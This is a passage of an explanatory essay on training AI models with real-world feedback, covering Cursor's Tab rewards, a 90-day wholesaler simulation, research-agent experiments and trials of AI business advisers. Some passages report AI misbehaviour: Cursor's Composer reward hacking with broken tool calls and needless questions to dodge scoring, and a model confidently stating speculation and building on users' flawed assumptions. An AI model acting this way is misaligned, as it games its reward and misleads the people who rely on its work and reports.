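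A suggestion takes attention to read, so a good assistant must also know when to show nothing. One solution is to train a second model that filters out suggestions the programmer will probably reject. GitHub Copilot, an older coding assistant, used a small filter of this kind, which took 11 facts into account, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Cursor instead put the cost of a bad suggestion into the reward for Tab itself. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

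$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The average reward is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an average reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. At 10% the average is −0.15, and the model does better by showing nothing. Changing the rewards changes the threshold, so a reward of 0.6 for acceptance and −0.4 for rejection would raise it to 40%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of moving to other places in the code.

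To increase the average reward *J*, Cursor uses a policy gradient, a standard method that adjusts a model's numbers *θ* according to

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big]$$

Here *s* is the state of the programmer's code, *a* is the model's response, and *π<sub>θ</sub>(a|s)* is the probability of that response. The last term in the formula is the change to *θ* that would make the response more likely, and training multiplies this change by the reward.

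The formula averages over the current model's own suggestions, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect their reactions. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, the model handles around 25 to 33 million requests in that time, although many lead to no suggestion.

The resulting model, which Cursor described in September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers accepted 30 of 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one and reject 49 instead of 70.

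Acceptance of a code suggestion is weak evidence that the code is good. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, in which a suggestion counts as accepted if the programmer presses Tab and as rejected if 10 seconds pass or the programmer makes another edit. A suggestion therefore gets a positive reward even if the programmer deletes it a minute later, and a negative one if it helps the programmer think of a better solution and type that instead. The signal also doesn't include bugs that appear next month, or whether the programmer still understands the program. Acceptance is a proxy for quality, like a satisfaction rating for advice, but programmers can judge a line of code on sight much better than most people can judge career advice.

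### Agents that wait 90 days for a reward

Agents also have trouble with delayed rewards. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, November 2026) puts language models in charge of buying for a simulated produce wholesaler. Every morning for 90 days, the model reads the sales records and suppliers' offers, places orders and writes notes for later. It can also cover shortfalls with emergency purchases at about two and a half times the wholesale price. After the last day, the simulator calculates a single score, the change in the value of the business.

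Profit is an objective measure, so this task is easier to grade than career advice. It is still difficult because results are delayed and because of credit assignment, which means working out which decisions caused a result. When shelves are empty, the records don't show how much customers would have bought. In some versions of the task, restaurants that receive incomplete deliveries reduce their orders over the following weeks. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, the business loses two-thirds of a restaurant's orders.

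Bansal and colleagues tested 16 leading models in 859 runs and compared them with a fixed rule that uses the past two weeks of sales, buys from the cheapest supplier and keeps a small reserve. The rule made an average profit of $6,412, and only three models beat it. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, while the worst lost $8,667. A scripted buyer that followed experienced wholesalers' practices made $10,795.

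The models often identified a problem but failed to act on it. In 107 of 136 cases where a model had written down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra recorded that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days, then kept ordering too little and ran out on nine of the next ten days. Of 323 runs where poor deliveries drove restaurants away, models linked the falling orders to their own shortfalls in 69. In only 12 of those did they also protect all six restaurants within three days.

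The comparison alone doesn't prove that slow rewards caused these failures, because most of the companies don't disclose which tasks they trained their models on. Bansal and colleagues' attempts to train a smaller open model give more direct evidence. Rewarding the model for restocking single items well each day raised its daily scores but lowered profit over the 90 days, because one morning's decisions affect later ones through deliveries, spoilage and cash. They then restored archived runs to a morning between days 60 and 85 and had the model finish the quarter four times from there. A continuation received a reward of 1 if it ended with more profit than the archived run and 0 otherwise. In one case, the archived run finished the quarter $3,632 down. Two continuations lost less and received 1, and two lost about $100 more and received 0.

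As with GRPO, the model learned nothing from a group of four identical rewards, and half of the 16 groups had a useful mix. Rewarding profit in dollars worked worse, even though it captures smaller differences between results. A crashed run counted as a $65,000 loss, which made the other runs in its group look excellent by comparison. Over four updates, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the simpler reward.

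On a business it had not seen before, the trained model lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 for the untrained one. The difference of $1,489 had a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. The change in behavior was clearer, as the trained model withdrew its protection for customers about once per quarter instead of about six times. Even this small experiment needed 64 continuations of 5 to 30 days each. Running them one after another would take a real company roughly one to five years, and it could not return to the same morning to try again. The simulator made the training possible by running much faster than real time, but real customers and suppliers may behave differently.

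### Policies and agents

Checkable work is easier to confuse with autonomous work because reinforcement learning researchers conventionally call whatever they train an "agent". The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner points out that textbooks did so by 1995, long before anyone trained today's large models, so the word is not evidence about what such training produces. Turner prefers "policy", meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs for each input. Cursor Tab is a policy in this sense, since it takes the code and cursor position as input and outputs either a suggestion or nothing. Nothing in the training formula requires the model to plan or pursue a goal.

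Turner allows that reinforcement learning may tend to produce agents. It can reward behavior that nobody knows how to demonstrate, and a model's current behavior affects what it learns from next, which might encourage longer chains of action. Turner considers each of these weak evidence, but leans toward the view that reinforcement learning trains models to combine abilities from earlier training in pursuit of goals. Experiments are needed to determine how far it does so.

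Turner writes about planning and goals inside a model, while the third premise is about how much of a task people hand over. Either can occur without the other. A navigation app compares thousands of routes but leaves the driving to a person, and a simple script can delete old files every night for years without planning anything. Turner's point therefore rules out one bad reason for believing the premise, that reinforcement learning must produce agents by definition, but it doesn't settle whether companies will find agents easier to train.

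Cursor has used people's reactions to train both Tab, its code completion tool, and Composer, its coding agent. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* reports that the company used the method on Tab first. According to a summary by daily.dev, Cursor produces a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, and training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code. Training also led to reward hacking, in which the model learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards. Although a good assistant sometimes has to ask questions, the model also learned to ask unnecessary ones to put off edits and avoid being scored on the work.

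### Why long tasks favor automatic checks

The third premise is more convincing as a claim about cost. A programmer evaluates a Tab suggestion in seconds and for free, because they have to decide whether to use it anyway. Few long tasks have such a cheap human check. Suppose a specialist who charges $100 an hour needs an hour to evaluate the result of one long run. With 64 attempts, grading one task costs $6,400, more than 13 times the $480 Erdil and colleagues estimated for the computing. A test suite can grade all 64 for very little money. Training on long unattended runs is therefore affordable mainly where the checks are automatic.

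A long task also needs something to respond to the system at each step. Wei equates being able to verify solutions with being able to create an environment for reinforcement learning, but this leaves out the responses a system gets before it finishes. A computer returns the output when a coding agent runs a command, but a person has to answer when an adviser asks what they want from a career. If that conversation takes two hours, 64 attempts take 128 hours of people's time. Developers can avoid this by choosing tasks in which a computer supplies both the responses and the final score, but a system can complete those tasks without a person.

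In this form, the premise allows for Cursor Tab, which takes one short action and gets a reaction almost immediately. It also allows for Taylor's use of Lean, where the model can practice on proofs without a mathematician and assist one later. Composer is a partial exception, since it carries out longer tasks and still learns from its users. But those users can reject a bad edit within minutes, and Cursor has enough users to collect billions of tokens of interaction.

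## Research judgment and the question of carry-over

The fourth premise, that skill gained on checkable tasks does not carry over to judgment, is easiest to test on research, which involves both kinds of work. A computer can check whether the code for an experiment runs, but a field may need years to find out whether the experiment was worth running. AI companies have trained models heavily on coding, so if the premise is wrong, models should also have become much better at choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

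### Taste

In the Redwood Research analysis of software agents, Greenblatt uses "taste" and "judgment" to mean making good decisions in cases that are not straightforward. He thinks models' taste is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability as agents. His tentative explanation is that taste comes either from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, or from reinforcement learning in the relevant field. Taste learned in one field does not seem to help much in another. In fields with little reinforcement learning, models would therefore gain taste mainly from better pretraining, which Greenblatt guesses is advancing two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

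If this is right, judgment can improve without anyone finding a good reward for it. Greenblatt thought that pretraining might advance especially fast in 2026 and that the weakness in taste might then shrink quickly.

Greenblatt's impression comes partly from trying to automate small AI safety projects. The agents could do pieces of fairly simple research that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. The biggest remaining obstacle was that they made somewhat bad choices, or thought something was good when it wasn't. He often compensated by having them do the project much more thoroughly, which created a lot of low-value work. He also suspects that poor training incentives explain some of the apparent stupidity, since an agent that has learned to finish early may have better judgment than its work suggests.

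### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested research judgment more formally. They took one research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt and how to detect when the data given to a prediction model have changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to produce its own paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

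They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the approaches the human authors had tried first.

The agents did badly at deciding what to do when an idea seemed to fail. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after weak tests on mostly artificial data. It had 110 hours left to design better tests, but it wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

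Each agent could also send its draft to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a model that reliably recognizes good research could provide a reward for training. But they can't tell whether their AI reviewer was such a model, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

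Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI system had written them. Some of the researchers who ran the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The design may have encouraged one of the failures, since the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. But a second run on the data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems.

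In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) cite this experiment, which all three worked on, as evidence of a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The experiment is decent evidence of a chasm but provides little evidence about whether it is growing, because it measured agents at only one time. METR's study of software patches is more relevant to growth because maintainers' scores rose more slowly than test scores, though METR considered that evidence weak.

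Newer models still have trouble with less tidy work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capabilities.

### Confidence and criticism

AI developers describe similar weaknesses in system cards, their reports on the testing of new models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had passed the thresholds for top human performance on all of its automated research tasks. In one task, the model made a program run 399 times faster, and the company treats a 200-fold speedup as equal to eight hours of human work.

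The same system card reports much weaker results for judgment. More than a dozen experts tested the model's knowledge of biology to assess the risk of misuse. They found that it could condense weeks of reading across several fields into one session. But it stated speculative predictions as confidently as established facts, and it tended to elaborate on a user's flawed assumptions instead of challenging them. Used as an adviser, such a model could make a bad plan more detailed and convincing.

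Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an update to the company's investors, lists further weaknesses from its reading of the card, including difficulty telling correlation from causation and working out which strategies will succeed where the model can't easily check. Elicit sells tools for hard-to-check questions, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

Anthropic's staff had also credited the model with several major research contributions. According to a passage of the card reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, these were real but smaller than they first appeared, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, still placed the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers.

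*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes that these weaknesses persist because models lack a training signal for abilities that are hard to infer from behavior, such as monitoring one's own thinking. It also suggests that existing benchmarks mostly leave these abilities out. Unlike Greenblatt's explanation, this one implies that more pretraining on the same kinds of text might not help much.

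### Training on mathematics, testing on something else

Researchers can test carry-over more directly by training a model on one kind of task and measuring it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and another learned to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. The table gives their scores, in percent, on four tests that need little step-by-step reasoning.

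| Test | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage, asked in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Recognizing invented information (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |
| Average | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved all four scores, while imitation made all four worse. To express how much of the gain carried over, Huan and colleagues use a transferability index:

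$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

The relative gain is the change in a score divided by the original score. For the copy trained with reinforcement learning, it averages 1.76 in mathematics and 0.52 on the four tests in the table, which gives an index of about 29.

Most of this comes from CoQA, where the original score was so low that an increase of 18.2 points counts as a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be below 5. The original model may have understood the passages but answered in the wrong form, in which case training could have raised the score without improving comprehension much. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics need not damage other abilities, but weaker evidence that it improves them broadly.

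*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. It first compares 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 percentage points in mathematics and 5.8 in coding, but lost 0.3 points on medical, legal, financial and fact-checking questions.

These models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 on everything else. With a different starting model, the same training raised scores outside mathematics by 1.4 points. The starting model may also explain much of the conflict with the Qwen experiment. Qwen3-14B-Base had a lot of room to improve, whereas the small model had already learned from the output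 of a strong reasoning model.

The copy trained on knowledge questions got significantly worse at answering them. Hu and colleagues infer that such questions have too little in common for practice on some to help with others. But because even direct practice did not help, it is hard to blame the mathematics copy's poor results on a failure of carry-over from mathematics in particular.

Carry-over is uneven even between tasks that a computer can check. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made models worse at coding, whereas the small model trained on mathematics in *Breaking Barriers* had improved at coding. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), training in other fields improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but helped little with logic, simulation and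 questions about tables. The fields that gained little are also less common in pretraining text. This fits Greenblatt's emphasis on pretraining, since reinforcement learning may mostly draw out abilities a model has begun to acquire.

Agents show a similar pattern on longer tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese coding model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The model's scores on six outside benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On a set of 20 software projects that take hours to build, it completed five after training, up from one. The researchers compared its work before and after training and concluded that it had mainly learned "a way of finishing work", since it already had most of the relevant knowledge. Such persistence is valuable, but the research agents whose papers were rejected could already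 finish their work and needed to recognize when to abandon it.

### When the target has no answer key

The medical and legal questions in these experiments have known answers, as do the four tests in the table. They all measure carry-over to different subjects. Carry-over to work that nobody can check automatically is harder to study, but DeepSeek-R1's creative writing is one hint that it exists. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) notes that the model writes remarkably well even though most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning. However, its other training might explain the writing.

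The experiment by Yin and colleagues is more informative because it included open-ended conversation, where training on checked mathematics produced about half the win rate of training directly on conversation. They also varied the reward and the prompts separately. Replacing the answer checker with a reward model while keeping the mathematics problems raised the win rate only from 29.9% to 34.3%. Keeping that reward model and switching to conversation prompts raised it to 61.2%. Closing most of the gap therefore required practice on open-ended requests.

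A model twice the size showed the same pattern, with a win rate of 35.6% after training on mathematics and 63.6% after training on conversation. A different judge gave the smaller model much lower rates, 8.9% and 21.9%, but conversation training still came out ahead. These results suggest that developers who want a better adviser should train it on requests for advice, even if the reward is imperfect.

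### What would count as success

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan published in April 2025, discussed what successful carry-over would look like. Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, thought AI companies might achieve a great deal by training on games, code and other simulated tasks. For example, ten million attempts at video games might reduce the number of real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to 10,000. Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who later co-wrote the article on the chasm, expected that much of the learning would have to happen inside real organizations, on real tasks.

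Cotra's version requires only that a model trained on games learn law from fewer examples, not that it be a good lawyer immediately. Most of the experiments above measure models straight after training on mathematics or code, so they do not test this. Yin and colleagues came closer by training one copy of a model on mathematics and then on the usual 5,000 conversation prompts. It won 48.8% of comparisons, against 61.2% for the copy trained only on conversation. On a second test of conversation the two were almost equal, at 80.3% and 79.4%. Training on mathematics first did not help noticeably, but the experiment used a small model and one round of each kind of training, which is far from what Cotra had in mind.

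Even 10,000 examples of advice could be slow to collect, because a company that followed 10,000 people at once would still wait years for the first batch of results.

Cotra also thought that agents were unreliable largely because they were poor at noticing and correcting their own mistakes, and that getting better at this might remove the need for huge amounts of real-world data. In the two rejected papers, noticing mistakes was easier than correcting them. The AI reviewer identified serious faults and the agents fixed small ones, but the agents never restarted a project to replace a flawed basic approach.

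Narayanan said the most convincing evidence against his view would be a real-world skill developed mostly in a laboratory, such as drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. Drafting a complaint would be a much harder test than answering legal questions, because the model would have to find out what matters to the client and decide what to leave out.

### Progress that a pass-or-fail grade hides

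A series of failures can make an ability look stagnant while it is improving, as in a 2026 experiment. The researcher asked 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce a 2018 study, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. In the 2018 study, two programs argue about which digit appears in an image, one for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels to a small neural network that acts as judge and picks a winner after seeing six pixels.

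The count rose for years before models began to pass regularly, starting with GPT-5. GPT-4 got neither the judge nor the game right. One of o1's three attempts was the first to include a real version of the search method the debaters use to choose pixels. Attempts by o3 looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the debaters cooperate. All three attempts by GPT-5.6 succeeded.

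Simple arithmetic shows how steady progress can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model meets each requirement with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all 14 is

$$P(\text{pass}) = q^{14}$$

At *q* = 0.7, an attempt meets almost ten requirements on average but passes less than 1% of the time. It passes 23% of the time at 0.9 and 75% at 0.98. Real requirements are not independent, but any grade that requires meeting all of them will hide much of the early improvement.

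The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that certain tasks are inherently uncheckable. The 14 requirements would have been little help in grading the poor attempts of 2023, but they became useful once models could produce partly correct programs. Some research tasks that seem impossible to grade today may also become gradable once models can partly complete them.

One task can show that this happens, but not how often. The researcher also chose the task after models had learned to do it, and choosing one on which they had made no progress would have led to a different conclusion. More importantly, reproducing a published study is mostly coding. The requirements could be listed because a correct version already existed, and the models did not have to decide whether the study was worth doing. Nobody can write an equally reliable list for an unanswered research question.

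The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that research judgment is not improving than against Greenblatt's claim that it is improving more slowly. The objection does apply to the two rejected papers. When Kirgis and colleagues turned off the model's extended reasoning, its literature reviews were worse and its writing was much worse, but they did not send those papers to the human graders. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models. Because the graders score quality, clarity, significance and originality separately, their scores could then show an improvement even if they reject the papers again.

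## Business advice to entrepreneurs and the problem of assigning credit

Profit can serve as an objective score for business advice, as it did for the simulated wholesaler. Researchers have tested how an AI business adviser affected real profits in a randomized trial.

### An AI mentor for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which Kenyan business owners got an AI mentor that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered through WhatsApp. The researchers recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements. The businesses ranged from fast-food stands to poultry farms, and the median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to get the mentor and 318 to get links to business training guides. The guides served as a placebo because earlier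 studies had found that owners rarely use such guides.

The mentor answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one of them. Owners reported their revenue and profit in three surveys before the mentor was introduced and in four over roughly the next two months. The researchers combined these figures into one index, measured in standard deviations.

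On average, the mentor raised the index by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so the true average effect could easily be zero. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the effect differed by how well the business had been doing. Among owners whose businesses had been below the median, those with the mentor did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Among owners above the median, the mentor may have improved results by over 15%. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. In the appendix by Otis and colleagues, the p-values after correction for multiple comparisons are 0.02 for the weaker businesses and 0.09 for the stronger ones.

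GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and current models are far more capable, so these effects are poor evidence of what an AI adviser could do today. Such effects are still just as hard to measure.

The researchers found no sign that stronger owners asked better questions, which would be the obvious explanation for the split. The median owner in both the stronger and weaker halves received 15 suggestions. A program trained to identify an owner's half from their questions was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

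Among weaker owners, 41% of those without the mentor mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their businesses, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their particular business. One started renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another found a new source of power for blackouts.

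*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the split to the owners' judgment about which suggestions to use. That is plausible, but this part of the analysis was exploratory and relied on owners' own descriptions. Stronger owners may also have had more money to carry out a good idea.

### What advice is worth

The trial suggests that advice has no fixed value apart from the person who receives it. A reasonable definition of its value is the expected outcome with the advice minus the expected outcome without it, given how the person responds:

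$$V(a,x) = \sum_d P(d \mid a, x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y(d)\mid x] \;-\; \sum_d P(d \mid \varnothing, x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y(d)\mid x]$$

*x* is the owner's situation, *a* is the advice and ∅ means no advice. *P(d|a, x)* is the probability that the owner does *d* after receiving the advice, and *Y(d)* is the profit that would follow. The formula assumes that advice affects profit only through what the owner does.

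Suppose the mentor sends two shopkeepers the same message, suggesting that they stock gas cylinders and cut prices. Stocking gas would raise either shop's monthly profit by 2,000 shillings, and cutting prices would lower it by 1,500. Neither shopkeeper would have done either thing unprompted. The table shows how likely each is to act on the suggestions.

| | Stocks gas | Cuts prices | Value of the message per month |
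|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper A | 30% | 5% | 0.30 × 2,000 − 0.05 × 1,500 = +525 shillings |
| Shopkeeper B | 5% | 30% | 0.05 × 2,000 − 0.30 × 1,500 = −350 shillings |

The same message is worth 525 shillings a month to A and costs B 350. A grader who saw only the message would have to give it the same score in both cases.

### From a message to a month's profit

Credit assignment is hard even for an agent, which has a record of its own actions. It is harder for an adviser, because someone else takes most of the important actions.

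The chain from advice to outcome starts with how much owners use the mentor. More than 85% of the Kenyan owners who were offered the mentor wrote to it, but the typical user sent only about nine messages, while one sent 402. An owner might then use two suggestions out of 15, changing one and starting the other a month later. The outcome depends on these choices, but also on the weather, the competition and the owner's health.

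That last step is very noisy. In the control group, monthly profit after the mentor's launch averaged 25,699 shillings, with a standard deviation of 27,924. An improvement of 0.1 standard deviations would be about 2,800 shillings, or 11% of average profit, which most owners would welcome. But the difference in monthly profit between one advised owner and one unadvised owner has a standard deviation of about 39,500 shillings, 14 times as large as the improvement.

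Early results can be the opposite of later ones. A price cut may bring in customers in the first week but reduce profit over the quarter, and a shopkeeper who starts selling gas has to pay for the cylinders before earning anything from them.

Every choice a person makes introduces selection, including whether to ask for advice, which suggestions to follow and whether to report what happened. In the Kenyan trial, 97% of owners completed all four later surveys, but the researchers had paid them for each survey and admitted only people who had already completed three earlier ones. An ordinary chatbot company would hear from far fewer of its users, and those whose businesses had closed might be the least likely to reply.

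### Why saved conversations are not enough

A company with a popular chatbot has millions of saved conversations, and some users come back to report that they took the advice and their sales went up. But the company doesn't know what their sales would have been without the advice. It might try to estimate this by comparing people who followed the advice with people who didn't.

A trial of personal advice shows how assigning credit can go wrong. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. The well-being of those who followed it had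 improved by 0.11 points more on the study's scale than that of those who hadn't.

Overall, the people who had discussed a problem were no better off at follow-up than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. In both groups, people who had followed a suggestion did better than those who hadn't, by 0.17 points in the control group. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who were ready to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. A company that had only the conversations about problems couldn't compare the two groups, and would probably conclude that the advice worked.

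Statisticians can try to correct for this by comparing people who followed the advice with similar people who didn't. This works only if the records include everything that affects both the choice and the outcome. For a shopkeeper, these factors might include savings, energy, a brother who can help on Saturdays and a rival who is about to close. Few of them will be in a chat log. Randomization removes the need to know them because it makes them the same in both groups on average.

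### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its "power") and only a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *δ* is the effect in standard deviations, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for those two error rates. For an effect of 0.1, *n* is about 1,570, or 3,140 people in all.

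That assumes an average improvement of 0.1 across everyone offered the advice. If only 30% follow it and the others get nothing from it, the measured effect falls to 0.03. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so each group must be about eleven times larger (1/0.3²), or roughly 17,400 people. Dividing 0.03 by 0.3 would recover the effect on those who followed the advice, but it would magnify the noise by the same factor, so the study would still need as many people.

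Careful measurement helps somewhat. The Kenyan trial measured each business up to seven times and adjusted for its earlier results. Judging by its confidence interval, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.16. A trial that measured each owner only once would have needed twice as many owners to do the same.

Attempts can be graded much faster in software. At the pace of the *SWE-MiniSandbox* experiments, a system with 128 coding environments can grade nearly 1,600 attempts an hour, and a company with 1,000 could grade more than 12,000. A trial of advice with 3,140 people and two months of follow-up produces one estimate for one version of the adviser.

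The comparison slightly overstates how hard it is to train a model to give advice, because reinforcement learning doesn't need a statistically significant result before every update. A model can learn from rewards that are mostly noise as long as the errors average out. But they average out slowly, and an effect half as large still takes about four times as much data to learn.

The effects of better advice would also be easier to measure. Detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations takes only about 100 people per group. Human advisers sometimes have large effects. In a trial with 930 entrepreneurs, businesses matched with volunteer marketing professionals had 51.7% higher monthly sales and 35.8% higher monthly profits than the control group (Nordqvist, 2026, *Marketing mentors helped Ugandan small businesses grow in a field experiment*). Even if an AI adviser did as well, training would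 still require detecting the difference between this week's version and last week's, which would probably be small.

### Newer trials

There is little evidence on how more recent AI advisers affect profits, although several trials are in preparation or under way. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* is the plan for a trial of Farmer.Chat, a farming adviser, in 600 Kenyan villages. The trial will measure crop yields and household income as well as farmers' knowledge, so the researchers must wait for at least one harvest. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization, is helping to run a 1,200-participant test of an AI adviser that small-business owners in Tanzania can speak to.

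One completed trial did find a large effect on revenue. In *Mapping AI into Production*, researchers told some of 515 fast-growing startups how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the control group and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Although the advice did not come from an AI, the trial is good evidence that information can change a firm's decisions enough to affect its income. The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. Outcomes like these are awkward to train on because a few very successful firms can account for much of the average.

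### Early indicators

A developer could reward something that predicts profit but changes sooner. Business knowledge and record-keeping are candidates. In a trial with 52 entrepreneurship students, *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) found that those who practiced with an AI tool called Vantage scored 67.6% on their final business plans, compared with 60.5% for the others. A business plan can be graded at the end of the course, but the business may take years to succeed or fail.

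Such gains may not last. *Text-message business training helped Kenyan entrepreneurs briefly, but gains faded* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a randomized study by the economist Muhammad Zia Mehmood. Lessons sent by text message improved owners' knowledge and management practices in the short term, but a year after launch the measured effects had disappeared. Training an adviser on the early results would have rewarded it for a temporary improvement.

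Usage is an even worse indicator. In the Kenyan mentor trial, the weaker owners sent slightly more messages on average than the stronger ones (18.7 against 15.5), but having the mentor made their results worse. The International Labour Organization's WhatsApp adviser, SABY, had exchanged more than 64,000 messages with 838 entrepreneurs by July 2026. Tsipursky (2026), in *Africa's Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count*, notes that these figures measure engagement and that effects on profit would require separate evidence.

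To validate an early indicator, researchers need to run several trials to the end and check whether the advice that improved the indicator most also improved profit most. Showing that owners who score well on the indicator also earn more isn't enough. Owners who keep good records, for example, may earn more because they are careful people, in which case persuading a careless owner to keep records might achieve little. Researchers would also have to repeat the check from time to time, because a model trained to raise the indicator may find ways to do so that leave profit unchanged.

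### Experiments on many users

Large companies can find enough people to test an adviser by giving different versions to randomly chosen users, much as websites test two designs of a page. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report experiments with generative AI on an online retail platform that involved millions of users and products. The platform also had the advantage of recording the outcome itself, since a customer either buys something or doesn't.

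The developer of a general chatbot rarely finds out whether a user's shop made money. A company that processes payments for small shops could see their revenue, and an experiment with 17,400 shops per group might need only a small share of its customers. Its experiments could then be precise, but with two months between advice and outcome, it could complete only six rounds of learning a year, one after another. Cursor updates its code-completion model about every two hours, so it could complete about 700 rounds in two months. Developers can avoid the wait with a user simulator, a model that plays the user, but a simulated shopkeeper has no real profits to measure.

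### Learning from advice already given

Off-policy evaluation offers a way to reuse old data. It estimates how well a new adviser would have done from the results of an old one, provided that the old one chose its advice partly at random and recorded the probabilities. The simplest estimate is

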